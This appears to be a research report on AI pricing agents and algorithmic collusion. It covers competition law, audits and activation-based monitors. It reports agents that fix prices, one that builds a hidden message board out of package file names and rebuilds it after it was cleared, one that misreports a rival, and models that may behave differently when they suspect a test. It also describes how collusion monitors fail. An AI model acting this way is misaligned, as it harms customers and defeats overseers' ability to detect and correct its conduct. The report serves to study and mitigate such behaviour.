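A seller's response to a rival's price cut can help show whether high prices come from collusion or from a failure to learn. A seller that has failed to learn may do nothing or respond haphazardly, whereas a cartel member punishes the cut. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested responded to price cuts by lowering their own prices, and thinking about a price war led them to charge more. Poor learning does not explain this behavior well, and it cannot explain the written agreements in Anthropic's game or the Arena. It remains a reasonable explanation for some cases in which researchers observed only high prices.

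The prompts may also encourage collusion. The published prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the model that it will be judged solely on its final bank balance. The reference page *Andon Labs* describes an Arena prompt, used with Claude Mythos Preview, that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. An agent with such instructions may treat the law as one more business risk. The results do not show what it would do if its user also told it to compete fairly.

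But a business that delegates pricing will usually want profit, so the instruction is realistic even if the threat is not. The demand for profit also doesn't fully explain the collusion, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. Opus 5.5 refused to collude in a contest that rewarded only money, while Opus 5 colluded in every game it played. Differences in their training or in the opponents they faced may explain this.

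The models' awareness that they are in a simulation is harder to rule out as a cause. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message and that no rule seemed to forbid it. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A model that believes no real customer will pay the higher price may collude more readily than it would in a real shop.

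A model could also behave better if it suspects that someone is testing its honesty. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper that describes it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders and bargained weakly. A model this suspicious might refuse to join a cartel because it expects the offer to be another trap.

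Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. If they cannot, they could treat real customers as badly as they treat simulated ones. Prices that AI sets in real markets would be better evidence than simulations, and may soon be available. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing. A study of such companies could repeat the German petrol station comparison and check whether margins rise only where competing sellers all use the tools.

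## Rules and designs that permit useful coordination and limit collusion

The message channels, memory, reputation records and binding contracts that help agents cooperate can also help them run a cartel. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends reputation records and binding contracts as protection against dishonest bargaining. But rival sellers could use the same tools to enforce a price agreement.

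Removing a feature such as a communication channel can make useful coordination harder, and it may not stop collusion. Opus 5 agents that could not talk to each other shared a computing budget badly. Anthropic's AI sellers still matched prices after losing their private channel. Agents can also build their own channels. During a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents used file names in a package manager as a hidden message board. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again.

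### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law lets rivals talk but restricts what they may say. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission need not prove that an exchange of planned prices raised prices, because such exchanges are so likely to do harm. Information is less risky to share when it is old, combines many firms' figures so that nobody can pick out one firm, or is as easy for customers to get as for rivals. But publishing a plan does not always make it safe. For example, a shop that says it might raise prices next month tells its rivals what it is considering while giving customers little they can use.

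If one firm sends a rival its planned price, even in a single message, the authorities may presume that the rival took it into account, unless the rival clearly objected or reported the message. A seller's agent that reads such a message and does neither could therefore create a legal problem for its company. Under the guidelines, a company also cannot defend itself by arguing that an algorithm chose the price.

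In the United States, the best-known case concerns software that recommends rents. The Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. The settlement proposed in November 2025 restricts the data and the software's design:

- The software may not use rivals' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
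- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and may not use active leases.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

San Francisco has banned rent-setting algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) object in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that an outright ban also excludes algorithms that make markets more competitive.

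California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another firm into adopting the tool's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because the complaint does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

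Neither US nor European competition law clearly forbids two agents from reaching a high price just by watching each other. US courts generally require an agreement, although they may infer one from parallel prices plus other evidence that the firms did not act independently. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts struggle to tell silent collusion from independent decisions, and that a remedy is hard to design. Judge Stephen Breyer asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. European law covers looser forms of coordination and does not require proof that firms intended to harm competition, but it also lets firms adapt to what they see rivals do.

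In Anthropic's pricing game, a court might treat the sellers' written minimum prices as an agreement between their companies, but it might find nothing unlawful in the prices the sellers matched without talking.

### Checking prices against a seller's own data

Hartline and his co-authors propose a test that does not depend on finding messages. A competitive seller charges whatever earns it the most, given its rivals' prices, while a cartel member deliberately charges something else. In the earlier drinks market, a seller that kept to the agreed price of $2.15 could have earned $38.10 more a day by charging $2.14. That difference is its regret, the same idea that Nakamura and colleagues used to measure a coalition's advantage. The audit has five steps:

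1. The seller's software records each price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability it had given to every possible price.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have sold. If the software charges $2.14 one time in twenty, each sale at that price counts twenty times, to stand in for the rounds when it charged something else.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
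4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every production cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
5. The auditor adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level, *r*.

If *c* is the assumed cost, π*ₜ*(*p*) the probability of charging *p* in round *t*, and *xₜ*(*q*) the estimated sales at price *q*, the regret over *T* rounds is

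Σ*ₚ* max*_q* (1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* π*ₜ*(*p*) [(*q* − *c*)*xₜ*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*)*xₜ*(*p*)].

The auditor examines each price separately because a seller may use private information to hide collusion. In one example, a seller recognises buyers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It couldn't earn more by charging every buyer the same price, so a simpler test would pass it. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 wherever it now charges 0.66, and the third step detects this.

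With enough data, both kinds of mistake are rare. At an error rate of 5%, a seller whose true regret is below *r* passes at least 95% of the time, and a seller whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails at least 95% of the time. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

2 ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/*m* + 1)²,

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *α* the error rate and *m* the lowest probability the software gives to any price. With ten prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, and a target of 5% of the highest price, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and a useful audit may need far less data, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

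The 2024 version also required sellers to charge every possible price occasionally, but the 2025 refinement drops this requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, so a seller cannot pass the audit by leaving gaps in its record.

The main weakness is the fourth step, because a high price can look competitive if the auditor overestimates costs. If a drink cost sellers $2.14 instead of $1.50, charging $2.14 would earn them no profit, and the cartel's price of $2.15 would look reasonable. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two learning programs, which mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller's regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its regret was about 0.003, so an auditor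 who thought that cost plausible would have passed the seller. Investigating the seller's real costs would help, as would requiring pricing software to log the costs users enter.

An honest seller can also fail the audit because its software is bad at pricing. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditing one seller at a time can miss links between sellers.

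This standard is stricter than current US law. A seller that keeps its price high only because it fears a price war would fail the audit, because the auditor assumes rivals' prices stay the same. Courts have declined to punish that behaviour on its own. Hartline and colleagues reply that pricing algorithms able to pass already exist, so requiring sellers to use them would not be a heavy burden. Judge Breyer's objection has less force if a regulator can tell firms how to comply.

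In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose an audit that needs no cost or sales data. The auditor takes a frozen copy of each seller's software, finds out what it would charge after every combination of recent prices, and maps where each combination leads. If the sellers compete, every combination can lead straight to the low price, whereas if they collude, a price cut typically leads first to a punishment price and only then back to the high one.

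Across 1,800 pairs of trained programs, three measures of this pattern correlated at 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the sellers' profits were. Correlations of that size may be enough to choose whom to investigate, but they leave more than half the variation unexplained. The method also misses cartels that threaten permanent punishment, because their prices never return to the high level after a cut. In a small game whose 101 equilibria are all known, 27 of the 28 that looked competitive contained such a threat. Language models would be harder to map than these programs, because the prices they set can depend on pages of text.

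### Reading what happens inside the models

Language models often write out their reasoning, which auditors can also check. But honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5's stated reasons matched how it set prices, but the prices stayed above the competitive level. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations were truthful would have found nothing wrong.

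Rose and colleagues look instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Their method works as follows:

1. Four agents on a committee discuss a decision and vote. The researchers run each of 50 scenarios twice, once with honest agents and once with some agents told to collude and given a private channel.
2. They record every agent's activations.
3. They train a simple classifier to separate colluding agents from honest ones. It gives each agent a suspicion score.
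4. They combine the four scores into one number for the group. One method uses the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two.
5. They flag the group if the number exceeds a threshold.

The team then tested the classifier on situations that were not in its training data. In a blackjack game, a card counter used innocent-sounding table talk to tell a partner when to bet heavily. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the best method detected every colluding pair. Claude Sonnet, given only the transcripts, detected 11 of 20, even with examples to learn from. In other unfamiliar scenarios, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method detected only 38% of collusion at the same threshold.

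Suppose a company checks 10,000 group conversations, 100 of which involve collusion. A monitor that detects 38% of collusion and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would catch 38 of the 100 and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. These error rates are uncertain because the tests included only 20 honest blackjack runs and 36 honest runs of the other scenarios. Even with no false alarms in 20 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

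Watching a group for longer could make alarms more reliable. The monitor would start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each round by a number that averages no more than 1 when the agents are honest. If it raised the alarm only when the score reached 100, an honest group would have at most a 1% chance of ever setting it off. If each round of collusion doubled the score, the alarm would come after seven rounds. Rose and colleagues set out this procedure but leave testing it to later work.

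The method did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it, and they sometimes approved it anyway. The researchers' five methods scored a collusive round higher than an honest one between 49% and 73% of the time, and three did no better than guessing, which would give 50%. The agents may have judged the work badly without meaning to collude, in which case there was less to detect. But the classifier may also have learned to recognise agents following an instruction to collude, which would make it much less useful against AI sellers that start fixing prices on their own.

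Another limit is that an auditor needs the activations of every agent in the group, and rival companies that rent closed models cannot supply them without the developers' help. Rose and colleagues also cite later work in which the monitor, at a fixed threshold, caught far fewer colluding agents when they were told about it.

### Comparing the designs

Because detection is unreliable, designers also need ways to make collusion harder or less profitable. Five options differ in what they prevent and what they cost:

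| Design | What it makes harder | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse or delayed data | Noticing and punishing a price cut | Less information for planning, and rivals can still see public prices |
| Structured, logged messages | Written agreements | Some useful messages and some privacy |
| A mediator that counts outsiders' losses | Deals that shift costs to outsiders | Someone has to estimate those losses |
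| A named person to whom agents can report | Plans that at least one agent opposes | Staff time and false reports |
| Different models for different parties | Coordination through shared habits | Misunderstandings, and deliberate agreements remain possible |

**Coarse or delayed data.** Making data coarser can do little harm to useful coordination. In the trading tests by Erdogan and colleagues, some models did better with rankings than with exact values. Delaying data is less certain to prevent collusion. In the earlier pricing example, two shops could keep prices high if *δ*ᵏ was at least 1/2, where *δ*ᵏ is the chance that they are still competing when a secret price cut is discovered. If that chance is 90% after a year, a 12-month delay does not break the cartel, and the delay would have to be more than six years to do so. The example assumes that a price war would last forever, so it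 overstates how stable real cartels are. RealPage's 12-month limit also serves to keep rivals' current rents out of today's recommendations.

**Structured, logged messages.** Agents that exchange forms instead of free text have fewer ways to make deals. Reid and colleagues recommend using such forms and logging agents' messages and reasoning. They also recommend monitoring images, code and the timing of actions, since agents can use any of these to send signals. But a form with fields only for dishes and prices would have had no place for Darius's request about the group dinner. Logs can also expose private facts such as Tom's appointment, unless agents handle those facts in a sealed environment. And training agents to produce logs that show no signs of collusion could teach them to hide it.

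A company that profits from its agents' collusion has little reason to adopt these controls, so Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require them. They also propose that a marketplace watch for synchronised price changes and automatically suspend the agents involved. Automatic suspension could punish ordinary competition. Hotels in a business district all face higher demand during the week, as Hartline and colleagues note, and their prices would rise together without any collusion. An audit would be a better first response to synchronised prices than suspension.

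*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a more gradual penalty, based on the expected harm from high prices. In its simulations, the penalty applied mainly when AI sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and it shrank as prices fell. A regulator using it would need a good estimate of the competitive price, whereas the audits by Hartline and by Eschenbaum and Meylahn try to avoid needing one.

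If a mediator set prices for the two shops in the earlier example and maximised only the shops' total payoff, it would keep prices high. If it also counted the customers' loss, it would lower prices when that loss was 3, but not when it was 1. To protect customers in both cases, designers could require the mediator to reject any plan that leaves customers worse off than competition would.

The shops would have no reason to let such a mediator set their prices, but they might use it for other tasks, such as coordinating a repair to shared software. The designer would still have to decide which outsiders to protect, since a rule that protected rivals from every loss would also block fair competition. A mediator that sees everyone's data can do harm if it serves the wrong people, and RealPage's software, as the Justice Department described it, resembled a mediator that worked only for landlords.

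**A person to whom agents can report.** A team lead can settle disputes within a team, but if the whole team is doing something wrong, an agent may need to report it to someone outside. This person could also object on a company's behalf when a rival's agent shares a planned price. It is unclear how often agents would report each other. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps because those that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat. Some agents would also misuse the reporting channel. In the Vending-Bench contest, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to penalise Opus 5 after breaking a price agreement itself. The person receiving reports therefore needs the logs to check them, as well as the authority to stop the agents.

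Having different parties use different models is at best a partial protection against collusion. Xu and colleagues had 20 models, each with three different prompts, bid in simulated auctions, then removed the part of each bid that the item's visible features could explain. What remained had a correlation of 0.053 between two copies of one model and almost exactly zero between different models, so copies did behave alike, but only slightly. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which prices rose less than half as much when the agents differed. Other experiments, however, found that variety did not reduce collusion.

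A company often cannot see which model its rivals use, so a marketplace might have to require companies to disclose their models. Anderson recommends variety for monitors too. Ideally, a monitor should come from a different model family than the agents it watches, because something that misleads one copy of a model may mislead the rest.

Disclosure would also help regulators judge how competitive a market is. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares. With four equal sellers, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one operator controls the pricing agents of two of them, a regulator could count those two as one, and the index would rise to 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 0.375. In data from cryptocurrency auctions, Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, and grouping the identities by operator more than tripled the index.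 They argue that counting independent decision-makers is more practical than proving a conspiracy, because one operator lawfully using several identities can leave the same traces as a cartel.
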